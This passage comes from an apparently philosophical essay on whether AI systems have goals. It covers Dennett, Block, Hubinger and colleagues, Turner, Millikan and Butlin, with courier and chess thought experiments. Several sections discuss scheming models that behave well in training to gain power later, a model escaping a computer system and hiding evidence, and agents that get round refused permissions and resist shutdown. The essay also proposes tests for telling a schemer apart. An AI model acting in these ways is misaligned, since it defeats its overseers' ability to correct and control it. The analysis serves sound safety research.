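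Soares had also argued that nobody can write out a plan for a long task in advance. A plan for ten experiments with ten possible results each would need 10 billion branches, while a scientist who digests each result as it arrives follows only one. This argument, which is close to Ginsberg's against universal plans, gives a good reason to expect computation along the way, but that computation might consist only of repeatedly choosing a good next step. One critic imagined a six-month project in which a person reviews an AI's work every hour and rewards whatever looks useful. The AI might help complete the project while aiming only at the reviewer's approval, if it aims at anything.

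The argument is hard to settle by experiment. One commenter gave 70 per cent odds that by December 2025 AI would write novels that beat a random bookshop novel half the time, and expected it to do so without having goals that carry over between situations. Readers can judge the novels, but another commenter objected that nobody yet knew how to measure whether a system is a tool or an agent.

### The intentional stance

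The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a broader version of the behavioural view in *True Believers* (1981). He described a method of prediction called the intentional stance, in which an observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. In Dennett's view, if an observer can reliably predict much of a thing's behaviour this way, it really does have beliefs and desires.

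Dennett considers the objection that a lectern would qualify, since one could say that it wants to stay where it is and so predict that it will. But the observer already knew that the lectern would stay put, so the method adds nothing. The method is much more useful in chess, where a typical position has dozens of legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen reasonable ones, and an observer who assumes that the player wants to win can ignore the rest.

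Dennett treats goals as real patterns in behaviour, not as matters of opinion. He imagines Martians who can predict a stockbroker's every finger movement from physics alone. They would still miss a real pattern if they failed to see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. An agent that can reach the depot by any of a hundred routes shows the same kind of pattern. The pattern can also be incomplete. Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer played as if it wanted to win until it was winning easily, then sometimes took longer than necessary to finish. Dennett's view allows that there may be no fact about exactly what such a player wants at that point.

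*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* argues that successful prediction is not enough to justify ascribing a goal. A single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does, so calling the room's temperature its goal adds no understanding. An animal, by contrast, seeks food in many ways in response to many different sensations, and these behaviours belong together because the animal thinks they will provide food. By this test, the case for ascribing a goal to Chapman's block-copying program is weak, because one routine deals with every obstruction. The case is stronger for an agent that can install a library, look for a copy or change the compiler, even if training compiled each of those responses.

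Dennett also separates the claim that an agent's behaviour shows the pattern of a goal from the claim that something inside the agent has roughly the same structure. The first can be true without the second. Dennett expects inner structure mainly because the number of situations grows explosively as behaviour becomes more versatile. A finite brain must therefore represent them compactly, though not necessarily with a separate item for each desire.

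### A machine that only looks up its answers

Ned Block's standard objection to behavioural accounts begins with a machine that has no such compact method. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagines programmers who list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party's replies all make sense. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin that way, picks one and types its next line. It then repeats the process with the longer conversation. It can respond sensibly to anything, yet Block gives it "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply. (Philosophers call this machine Blockhead, but it has nothing to do with Chapman's program of the same name.)

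Block compares the machine to a man who plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. He plays brilliantly, but his moves are no evidence of his own ability at chess. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

Nobody could build the machine. Block estimates that it would need about 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, assuming 100 sentences with 10<sup>15</sup> sensible choices for each. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) uses a shorter conversation of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, which still needs 10<sup>400</sup> entries. It proposes a measure called intelligence density, which for a table of $m$ answers with $b$ bits each is

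$$\mathcal{I}=\frac{\log_2 m}{mb}.$$

The courier's table of 25,625 two-bit directions scores about 0.0003, and the conversation table scores about 10<sup>−400</sup>. The score falls as a table grows, no matter how good its answers are.

Block replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is arguing against a definition of intelligence. His argument therefore has little bearing on real systems. If a table of the required size can't exist, a system that responds well in that many situations must be doing something other than looking up responses. Flexible behaviour can therefore be good evidence of richer processing, even though the two are not the same thing.

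The argument carries over fairly easily from intelligence to goals. The table for the depot directs the courier well, and one could say that only its compiler wanted the parcels delivered. But Soares isn't defining the ordinary word "want", so Block's example can't refute the definition. The example also offers little reassurance about safety, because a table that held everything a scheming AI would do in every possible situation would deceive people exactly as the AI would, whether or not it had a goal.

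A trained network is usually much smaller than a table of its own training data. Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer learned from 15.3 billion move values, each in one of 128 bins. Storing those values uncompressed would take 107 billion bits, about 12 times the capacity of the network's 270 million weights at 32 bits each. The network also solved puzzles that were almost all absent from its training data. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a learned procedure can calculate 13 × 12 even though a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't include it. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a network that at first memorized sums in modular arithmetic (the arithmetic of a clock face), then learned a general method and removed the memorizing parts.

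Block's machine therefore has little in common with networks that generalise, and Block says a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own. But a compact method may not be enough for intelligence. Block also doubts the intelligence of an imagined computer that stores no replies but reproduces a philosopher's behaviour by calculating the paths of all the particles in the philosopher's body. A network that has distilled the results of a search might raise a similar doubt. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects Block's reasoning altogether and argues that the nature of the machine's linguistic behaviour matters, rather than that of its processes.

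### Changing the end and keeping the skill

A stricter standard than Soares's asks for a represented end. The best evidence for one is that changing it turns the same skill to a different purpose. Let $P(e\mid g)$ be the share of tests in which an agent reaches end $e$ when an experimenter has set its internal state to $g$. If $g_X$ and $g_Y$ stand for the ends X and Y, one would expect

$$P(Y\mid g_Y)\approx P(X\mid g_X)\qquad\text{and}\qquad P(X\mid g_Y)\ll P(X\mid g_X).$$

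After the edit, the agent should pursue the new end, Y, about as well as it pursued the old one, and reach the old one much less often. The tests should include obstacles on the way to Y, because an edit that only turned the agent in a new direction would be weak evidence of a goal. The experimenter must not retrain the agent between the tests before the edit and those after it.

Several systems partly meet this standard. Clamping the goal compass in the Manhattan network set the taxi's heading for the next 12 moves, which is less than guiding it round obstacles to a new address. Fang and Rajan's network headed for whatever place its record marked as rewarded. The Sokoban agent pushed boxes to wherever the targets were, but giving it any other kind of aim would have been much harder.

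It is easier to find a representation of a goal inside a system than to show that the system uses it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested a language-model agent that moved across a grid towards a goal. Probes recovered a coarse map of the grid from the agent's internal activity, including the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the agent's actions broadly agreed with that map. As the agent reasoned, its internal activity came to represent less about the layout and more about its next action. The study recommends examining representations as well as behaviour, but agreement between the two is weaker evidence than a successful switch.

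*AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a language agent whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The surrounding program passed this goal to the agent's planning module with a summary of its memories, and the agent also took its goals into account when deciding what to notice. The paper argues that the agent's behaviour would be very hard to explain without mentioning the party, and that a dispositional account of desire, which looks at how an agent tends to act and think, should count the goal as a desire. Language agents can be very easy to redirect, however. Replacing the party with a funeral in this agent's description would presumably give it a different desire.

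Dennett's thermostat example casts doubt on the standard that a system has a goal only if it can be redirected. An engineer can attach a simple thermostat to a water tank or a train, and it will regulate the water level or the speed instead. If the engineer gives it eyes, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer, it becomes harder to use for anything but heating, but there is more reason to say it has beliefs about heat. So failure to redirect a system doesn't show that it has no goal, because its skills may fit one end too closely to be used for another.

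If developers can easily redirect a system, that shows the system represents its end, but it also suggests that the system wouldn't resist a change to that end, which was Christiano's point about prompts. The worrying systems are those that represent an end their developers can't find, or that act to stop developers from changing it.

### Goals as summaries of behaviour

Belrose and Pope doubt that training will produce a general engine that pursues whatever goal is put in a separate slot. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they quote Millidge's argument that this separation is inefficient, because the engine has to keep information that would matter only for other goals and can't take shortcuts that work for just one. For example, a courier's table that works for any of the 25 destinations has 25 times as many entries as one for a single depot. A search, however, uses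 the same map for every destination, so the inefficiency mainly affects compiled skill.

They also argue that we may learn little about what a system does from its explicit inner objective. In their example, a hospital uses a language model to propose $N$ plans for an operation, and a classifier to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice suit. The system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. With a huge $N$, it would be more likely to find plans that exploit the classifier's quirks than clever ways to avoid being sued. One such plan would be to clean the operating theatre for ever and never operate. The system would have no reason to blackmail the hospital's managers, because such a plan wouldn't have the features that the classifier learned to associate with safety.

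A goal realist could answer that the system does pursue a goal, a low classifier score, and that Belrose and Pope have shown only that this goal differs from avoiding lawsuits. But the system pursues a low score only by choosing among the plans available to it. It searches, and it has a replaceable objective, but it would do nothing if an engineer began to replace that objective.

Belrose and Pope next argue against the idea that a goal has one exact content. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at a fly is aiming at flies or at little black dots. Where most dots are flies, both aims feed the frog equally well, so natural selection can't favour one over the other. Fodor saw this as a problem for Darwin's theory, while Belrose and Pope see it as a problem for goal realism. An experimenter can settle part of the question by offering the frog some dots that aren't flies.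 But the frog will always be unable to make some finer distinctions, and it seems reasonable to say that its aim is vague to that extent.

They prefer to predict an AI's goals from the behaviour in its training data. They admit that this data may illustrate conflicting aims, and that it is an open question which will dominate in new situations. They also argue that an agent's goals can't change without changing what it would do in some possible situation. Even if that is true, nobody can test every situation. Two agents may behave identically in a million tests and differ in the next, and a developer who knows how each works has a better chance of predicting that difference.

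Joe Carlsmith, whose report on scheming Belrose and Pope were criticising, objected that explicit goals help to explain what people do. Someone buys a plane ticket because they want to go to New York and can see how the ticket will get them there. An account that starts from patterns of behaviour could miss this kind of explanation. Belrose and Pope may disagree with Carlsmith less than it sounds, since one of them told a different critic that they hadn't meant to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. The remaining disagreement seems to be largely about whether those goals will work the way the ticket-buyer's does.

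### Clean and messy goals

Carlsmith, in *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, had already taken a position between the two. A system with a clean goal stores it apart from the beliefs and reasoning that serve it. In a messy system, habits, impulses, skills and wants are tangled together and hard to tell apart. A brittle set of habits can look like a goal until circumstances change slightly, while sturdier systems adapt. Carlsmith treats this as a matter of degree and puts people somewhere in the middle, since they can reason through an unfamiliar task but also take a cookie without deciding to.

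Explicit means-end search works better when tasks and obstacles vary widely, while compiled habits work better when an agent must act quickly in a narrow range of situations. An experienced bond trader with good instincts will often beat one who reasons through each trade, though the same instincts might fail in cryptocurrency. Carlsmith therefore expects even somewhat superhuman AI to remain somewhat messy, combining explicit reasoning with habits. This messiness doesn't make it safe, since people are messy too and many of them seek power.

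Goals are harder to swap in a messy system. If training changed the system's goal, its habits and patterns of attention might also have to change before it could pursue the new one well. Carlsmith imagines two equally clever and fit workers on a factory farm. Fred enjoys the work and doesn't care about the animals. Bob loves animals and took the job to earn money for animal charities. Bob will probably do the job worse however hard he tries, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals as well as why he is there.

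### Two couriers, three changes

Suppose two couriers deliver to a depot two streets east of the north-west corner. One searches the morning's map for a route, and the other uses the table of single closures. When the first street east of the corner is closed, both take the same four-street detour to the south as before. If they break ties in the same way, no test with one closure can distinguish them by their routes.

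Now the roadworks also close the street that leads east from the next junction south. The searching courier goes one junction further south before turning east, and arrives after six streets. The table has no entry for two closures, so suppose the courier using it looks up the nearer one. At the corner, the entry is "south". At the next junction, the new closure is nearer, and with only that street closed the shortest route leads back north through the corner. This courier therefore walks back and forth between the two junctions forever. A table that covered up to two closures would fix this, but it would have 20,525 entries, and an examiner would need to close three streets to expose it.

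The second change moves the reward to deliveries made to a shop elsewhere in the district. As when the depot moved, the searching courier needs only a new marker, while the other needs a new table. But this difference comes from the marker, not the search. A courier with a table that covered every destination would also pass the test. A searcher that relied on a value function learned when deliveries to the depot were rewarded might fail, because it would still give higher scores to routes towards the depot.

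The third change is to the time available. With only the first street closed, eight junctions are closer to the corner than the depot is, counting the corner itself. If the courier has time to mark only eight junctions, the search ends without finding a route, while the table gives its answer in one step.

| Change | Searching courier | Courier with the table |
|---|---|---|
| One street closed | Arrives in 4 streets | Arrives in 4 streets |
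| Two streets closed | Arrives in 6 streets | Goes back and forth |
| Reward moved to a shop | Goes to the shop | Goes to the depot |
| One street closed, time to mark 8 junctions | Finds no route | Arrives in 4 streets |

By Soares's standard, both couriers want to reach the depot, but the searcher has the stronger want because it can get around more obstacles when it has enough time. A goal realist who requires the end to be represented would attribute a goal only to the searcher, because only it has the marker. This would be true even on the morning when the searcher is stuck at the corner and the other courier is on its way to the depot.

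Real networks fit these columns less neatly. The Sokoban agent had compiled a search procedure, so extra time helped it up to a point. An experimenter can learn much from an agent's failure only by changing one thing at a time and knowing roughly what the agent's training covered.

### What scheming would require

A schemer, in Carlsmith's sense, behaves well in training because it has calculated that this will help it or other AIs gain power later. It needs to represent some later outcome, understand that it is being trained, predict what good behaviour will achieve, and be ready to stop behaving well at the right time. Carlsmith suspects that this takes a cleaner kind of goal than many training tasks do. AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft, adapts flexibly enough to win, but it would have to become much more goal-directed before it could play well as part of a plan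 to gain power.

The calculation doesn't have to happen every time. A person who has decided to hide their dislike of a manager doesn't work out the reasons again each morning. A model could similarly reason once that it should behave well, then do so out of habit while watching for an opportunity. If training later built that habit into the weights, even the first calculation might no longer appear in what the model writes.

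Training could also, in principle, compile a pattern of behaving well only when there are signs of oversight, which the model would follow without any calculation. Carlsmith's definition of scheming would exclude such a model, although it would behave as well under observation as a schemer. Belrose and Pope think that training is biased against this pattern, because networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, and a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle cues. They also expect long chains of if-then reasoning to be hard for networks, and put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less.

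According to one reply to them, written after the release of GPT-5, deception does take extra computation, since the deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and the story. But on this view we can infer little from that about a powerful future AI, because anyone who assumes such an AI has already assumed that it can plan and deceive. The reply seems right about the ability to deceive, but it leaves open whether training would give the model a reason to use that ability.

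Online search matters most when the opportunity is new. To escape from an unfamiliar computer system and hide the evidence, a model would have to combine steps that it had not combined in training. Compiled skill could supply many of the steps, but probably not their order. Today's models can combine only a few steps without writing them down, judging by Xu and colleagues' puzzles, in which GPT-5.4 managed chains of five to seven links. A long and unfamiliar plot would therefore probably leave traces in the model's written reasoning, where people might catch it. Some of Soares's critics relied on this when they said that the aims of current agents are easy to read, though one of them added that a lot of reinforcement learning could change that.

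Other dangerous behaviour does not require plotting. An agent rewarded in training for finding a way past every failed command may also get round a refused permission, because the two look much alike. If it also treats an attempt to stop it as a fault to fix, it will resist being shut down, even if it has no long-term aim and hides nothing. Broad compiled skill is enough to produce this behaviour, so this part of Soares's warning depends least on how we define a goal. How far the habit spreads depends on how closely oversight resembles the obstacles in training.

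A revaluation test could help to distinguish a schemer from a model with a compiled rule. The experimenter would leave all the signs of oversight in place but convince the model that good behaviour no longer served any later purpose, for example because its developers were about to delete it whatever it did. A model that behaved well only for a later benefit would no longer have a reason to, while one with a compiled rule triggered by signs of oversight would carry on as before. A model that was simply well behaved would also carry on, so the experimenter would need a second test, with the signs removed, to tell those two apart. The first test could also miss a schemer that suspected a trick, because it would still have a reason to behave.

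## Does the goal belong to the policy or to the training that shaped it?

After training, a policy's weights are fixed, and each move follows from them and the current input. One could therefore argue that the policy itself pursues no goal. On this view, any pursuit of a goal happened during training, when an algorithm repeatedly adjusted the weights to increase the reward. The policy only carries out the result, much as the courier's table carries out the choices of whoever compiled it. The opposite view is that training gives a policy goals of its own, as learning does for an animal, and that the policy keeps them after training ends.

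If a system's goal belongs to the training that shaped it, a developer who wants to know the goal should study what training rewarded, but if the goal belongs to the policy, the reward is only a clue to it.

### Optimized and optimizer

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system was optimized to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for ways to do that. An optimizer, in their sense, searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on what happens inside it, and we can't tell from its behaviour alone.

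A learning algorithm is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. The network it produces may also be an optimizer. If so, it has its own objective, which may differ from the training objective. Hubinger and colleagues point out that once training is over, the network's actions no longer depend on the training objective.

Their distinction therefore supports the first view only for policies that don't search. It also sets a high standard for what counts as an optimizer. The network trained on Manhattan's streets steers by its goal compass without comparing routes, so, like the bottle cap, it would not count as one.

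### The evolutionary parallel

Biologists have had a similar argument about natural selection. Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, describe organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than maximizers of fitness, which is roughly success in passing on genes. Someone salts their eggs because they like salt, not because they are trying to have more descendants. The taste probably evolved because salt was necessary and hard to find in the Pleistocene. Selection produced it over many generations, but can't adjust a person's behaviour to suit a particular meal. Some evolved mechanisms do seek goals, such as staying warm or protecting an infant, but none of them seeks fitness itself.

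In an earlier paper, *The Past Explains the Present* (1990), Tooby and Cosmides trace the confusion to a superficial resemblance. Evolution and the goal-seeking parts of a mind both involve feedback, so people treat the "goal" of evolution as the organism's goal. They argue that even the ability to plan depends on evolved ways of classifying situations. The Sokoban agent's planning similarly depended on its training, since it worked out new routes using a procedure that suited small boards.

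The parallel between evolution and training is a reason not to assume that a policy wants whatever its training rewarded. It doesn't show that the goal lies in the training instead, because Tooby and Cosmides regard evolution's "goal" as a metaphor too. Machine learning differs because a programmer writes down the objective and the algorithm calculates it. Hubinger and colleagues, who also compare training to evolution, say the analogy would not survive close scrutiny.

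### A mouse on ice

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose a test that takes training into account. They define an agent as anything that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can step left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75 per cent of the time and slips the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse steps right, its chance of getting the cheese is

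$$0.75\times0.9+0.25\times0.1=0.70,$$

and if it steps left, 0.30. Now suppose an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time. The two chances swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will step left. It would also step left if the ice changed so that it usually slipped. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly won't change if the pipe gets wider, so it is not an agent.

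A thermostat fails the test by itself. If somebody alters the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the alteration, so the thermostat together with its creation process passes. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most policies trained by reinforcement learning. A frozen policy generally won't adapt, but training in the altered world would have produced a different policy. The agent is therefore the system that includes the training, not the policy alone.

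It isn't always clear which changes should count. Adding a wall to a Sokoban level changes where a step leads, and the frozen agent often replans around it. If the wall counts as a change in how actions affect the world, the agent passes without retraining, but if it is part of the agent's input, the agent is applying an unchanged policy to a new input. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a related objection to Kenton and colleagues' method, which needs special "mechanism" variables that set how the ordinary variables depend on one another. Nothing in the method determines what makes a variable a mechanism. One can describe the same situation with or without these variables, and the method finds an agent only when the description includes them.

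Kenton and colleagues accept that the answer depends partly on how the system is described. In one common kind of reinforcement learning, a critic predicts the reward for each action, and an actor chooses the action the critic rates highest. In a detailed description, these are two agents, one aiming to predict accurately and the other to follow the critic's ratings. In a coarser description, they are one agent aiming at reward. The training may therefore have no single goal to which the policy's behaviour could be attributed.

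### Purposes that come from a history

Some philosophers also look to the past, but conclude that a thing's history can give it a purpose of its own. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives roughly this definition: a thing has the proper function of doing F if it is a copy of earlier things that did F, and it exists partly because they did. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping blood. A thing can also get its function from whatever produced it, if the producer's own function is to bring about F by making things of that kind. Tools get their functions in this way from their makers' intentions.

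This definition has the advantage of allowing for failure. A broken can opener is still for opening cans, though it can't open any. Millikan explains in *Biofunctions* that such cases are a problem for accounts that consider only what a thing can currently do. For the philosopher Robert Cummins, a part's function is whatever it contributes to an ability of the whole that somebody wants to explain. On this account, clouds have the function of producing rain in the water cycle, but they have no purpose and can't malfunction. Millikan thinks both ideas are useful, since Cummins's explains how a system works and hers explains why its parts are there.

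Fred Dretske used a creature's past to explain how its thoughts can cause its behaviour. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, Dretske (2004) distinguishes a triggering cause, which sets something off, from a structuring cause, which explains why that trigger has that effect. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, but the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Learning can also be a structuring cause. Suppose a bird finds that red pellets taste good and learns to peck at them. A state of its visual system now triggers the pecking because that state occurred when red pellets were present during learning. So for Dretske, the bird pecks because of what the state represents.

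This would also apply to a frozen policy. The policy no longer learns, but its past learning still explains why a pattern of activity inside the network leads to one move rather than another.

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) argues that Dretske's conditions are too permissive. AlexNet, a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, learned to output "panda" when it is in a state that correlates with pictures of pandas. It meets the conditions, yet it doesn't seem to pursue anything. AlexNet learned from the correct label for each picture, and its answer had no effect on which picture came next. In reinforcement learning, a system's actions affect what it encounters next, and it has to discover which actions lead to later reward.

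One of Butlin's examples is Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the reward that will eventually follow from action $a$ in situation $s$. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

$$R+\gamma Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),$$

where $R$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ the discount factor, $s'$ the new situation and $a'$ the best action there. Suppose a quiet chess move makes checkmate possible on the next turn, a win is worth 1, and all the estimates start at 0. With no discounting, and with each update correcting half the error, the first win raises the estimate for the mating move to 0.5. The next time the player makes the quiet move, its error is 0 + 0.5 − 0, so its estimate rises to 0.25, although the move itself earned nothing. The player is learning to make the quiet move because of what it leads to.

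Butlin counts a system as an agent with goals only if it came to act as it does through learning that is sensitive to the consequences of its actions. Other systems, such as AlexNet and the heart, can have functions without having goals. On this account, an agent whose developers have frozen its weights is still an agent, because the learning still explains its actions. A network that learned by copying a reinforcement-learning agent is not an agent, even if it makes the same choices.

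### What reward does to a policy

Even if training gives a policy a goal, the goal may not be reward. Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward is best understood as a signal that changes the policy. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the tidying, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. The robot may later learn that the button produces reward, but that gives it no reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened a decision made for the sake of the button. If the robot cares about tidying, it may avoid the button, since pressing it could change the robot so that it no longer tidies.

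Training that selects policies for high reward need not produce policies that seek reward. Evolution selected organisms for fitness but did not produce organisms that seek it. Turner adds that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets a reward exactly when rubbish reaches the bin, a policy that seeks to get rubbish into the bin will do as well as one that seeks reward.

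Turner's argument was about methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. It does not cover MuZero, which predicts rewards and uses the predictions to choose its actions. Turner also accepts that a policy could come to seek reward if it already acted on thoughts about reward, because training would then strengthen those thoughts. He now thinks this is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models have already learned about reward when their reinforcement learning begins.

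### Three players with the same weights

Three hypothetical chess networks have exactly the same weights, so they always choose the same move, each in a single forward pass. The copyist was trained to predict the move that Stockfish rated highest, as one of Ruoss and colleagues' networks was. The self-taught player played against itself, and after each game its training made the winner's moves more likely. The accidental player was never trained, and its weights appeared by chance in a faulty memory chip.

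The third player cannot be an ordinary copy of a trained network. In Millikan's terms, copying a file is a form of reproduction, so the copy inherits the original's functions. The third player has to arise by accident, and for a network with 270 million weights of 32 bits each, the odds against that are about 10<sup>2,600,000,000</sup> to one.

Butlin's paper covers each kind of player directly. The other rows apply the authors' definitions.

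| View | Copyist | Self-taught player | Accidental player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues: what did training optimize it for? | Matching Stockfish | Winning | Nothing |
| Hubinger and colleagues: is it an optimizer? | Only if it searches internally | Only if it searches internally | Only if it searches internally |
| Kenton and colleagues: is the frozen network an agent? | No | No | No |
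| Kenton and colleagues: is it an agent together with its creation process? | Yes, if that includes Stockfish | Yes | No |
| Millikan: does it have a purpose? | Yes, to match Stockfish and probably to win | Yes, to win | No |
| Dretske: is it an agent? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Butlin: does it have a goal? | No, only a function | Yes, to win | No |
| Turner: what does it aim at? | Whatever its weights make it seek | The same | The same |

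The copyist needs Stockfish in the fourth row because its own training only reproduces labels. If the rules of chess changed, training on the old labels would produce the old player again. Stockfish's search would produce new labels once somebody gave it the new rules. The self-taught player's training would adapt to the new rules by itself.

The accidental player could beat most people at chess, so many will find it hard to accept that it has no purpose. Millikan considers a harder case, a molecule-for-molecule double of a living person that forms by chance. By her definition, the double's heart is not for pumping blood, and when it scratches an itch, the scratching has no function. She replies that the double is like fool's gold, because it shows all the signs of purpose without having any. Such accidents don't happen, so in practice the signs are completely reliable. That seems a fair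 defence of a theory about what purposes are in our world, but the double would still scratch its itches and the accidental player would still checkmate its opponents, even without purposes.

Butlin's line between the copyist and the self-taught player is harder to defend for practical purposes. No game could reveal the difference, and a developer who lost the training records could not recover it from the weights. Butlin draws the line because the two players' moves have different explanations. The self-taught player makes a move because such moves led to wins, and the copyist makes it because Stockfish's labels contained it. But if a company trained a smaller network to copy the self-taught player and used the copy instead, the goal would disappear on Butlin's account, then gradually return if the company gave the copy some self-play.

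Kenton and colleagues' definition also implies, oddly, that no agent is left if the company deletes the self-taught player's training program, even though the player goes on winning. The definition is more useful for explaining how a policy became good at something than for predicting what it will do now. The optimizer test does depend on the player's present state, and it gives the same result for all three players. But it would treat a network that wins by recognising thousands of tactics as no more goal-directed than a bottle cap, unless somebody found a search inside the network.

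### When the world changes

Suppose the rules changed so that a player who gives checkmate loses, and nobody retrained the networks. All three would still give checkmate exactly as before. If we already know a player's weights and the position, knowing its history doesn't help us predict its move.

But nobody can yet read a large network's aims reliably from its weights, so its training history is still useful evidence. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze, where every door in training is red. It may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and either policy earns full reward in training. In a maze with a blue door and a red object elsewhere, the first policy leads the agent to the door and the second leads it to the object. A developer can't tell from the training record which policy the agent has, but can see from it that the agent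 should be tested with doors of other colours.

A few exceptions in training may not be enough to determine whether a policy learns to seek doors or red objects. If one training maze in a hundred had a blue door and a red decoy, a perfect door-seeker would succeed in 100 per cent of the mazes and a perfect red-seeker in 99 per cent. Training would favour the door-seeker only slightly, and a developer who looked only at the success rate could easily miss the difference.

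Tooby and Cosmides argue that an organism's behaviour stays adaptive only to the extent that present conditions resemble past ones in the ways its adaptations rely on. The red-seeker would probably still succeed if the doors were larger, but not if they were painted a different colour. Sometimes an old habit happens to serve a new goal, as when the chess network's habit of capturing pieces won it some games of Horde.

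Hubinger and colleagues expect a network that is itself an optimizer to pursue its own objective more robustly in new conditions, because it calculates its behaviour from that objective. This makes a wrong objective more serious. If the maze changes, a red-seeker that plans could find its way past new obstacles to the wrong object, whereas one that follows simple habits might get stuck. Soares's example of birth control is a similar case, since people could invent it only by planning.

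### When learning continues

If training continues after the change, what it rewards again becomes a better guide to the policy's behaviour, though with a delay. The red-seeker stops earning reward, and training gradually shifts it towards blue doors. During this period, Kenton and colleagues' larger agent, the policy together with its training, is present and adapting. But the policy keeps acting on its old aim until enough updates accumulate, and by then it may have done something that can't be undone. A schemer might also behave well to keep training from changing its aim.

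In-context learning lets a policy adapt while its weights stay frozen. Suppose a network replaces the mouse and receives a record of its steps and whether each one led to cheese. Throughout a task the cheese stays mostly on one side, and the network starts with a 95 per cent probability that this is the right-hand side. A network that had learned to use its record well would start stepping left after four failures in a row, by the same kind of arithmetic as for the closed corridor.

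Such a network passes Kenton and colleagues' test without retraining, at least for changes that appear in the record and that training prepared it to respond to. This is consistent with their claim, which is only that frozen policies are "in general" not agents. They also note that people pass easily because one can tell them about a change. Language-model agents can now often do the same, adjusting a plan when a user explains that a tool works differently.

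A recurrent network trained by reward over several episodes qualifies under Butlin's account, since its training was sensitive to the consequences of its actions. The account is harder to apply to Lee and colleagues' transformer, which learned only to predict the actions that researchers had labelled as best. Yet when the transformer acts, each action affects what enters its record, and the rewards in that record change what it does next. Butlin requires learning that has the function of promoting reward. One could say that the transformer's adaptation has this function, because the researchers wanted a network that finds rewards, or that its only function is to predict labels.

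For a language-model agent, part of the goal is in the record too, where a user can change it. Suppose the agent directs the courier and the user writes that the depot has closed and today's parcels should go to the shop. If the agent sends the courier to the shop, it has taken the destination from the message. If it keeps sending the courier to the depot, even though it can repeat the new instruction correctly, a goal that training left in the weights has probably overridden the user's request.
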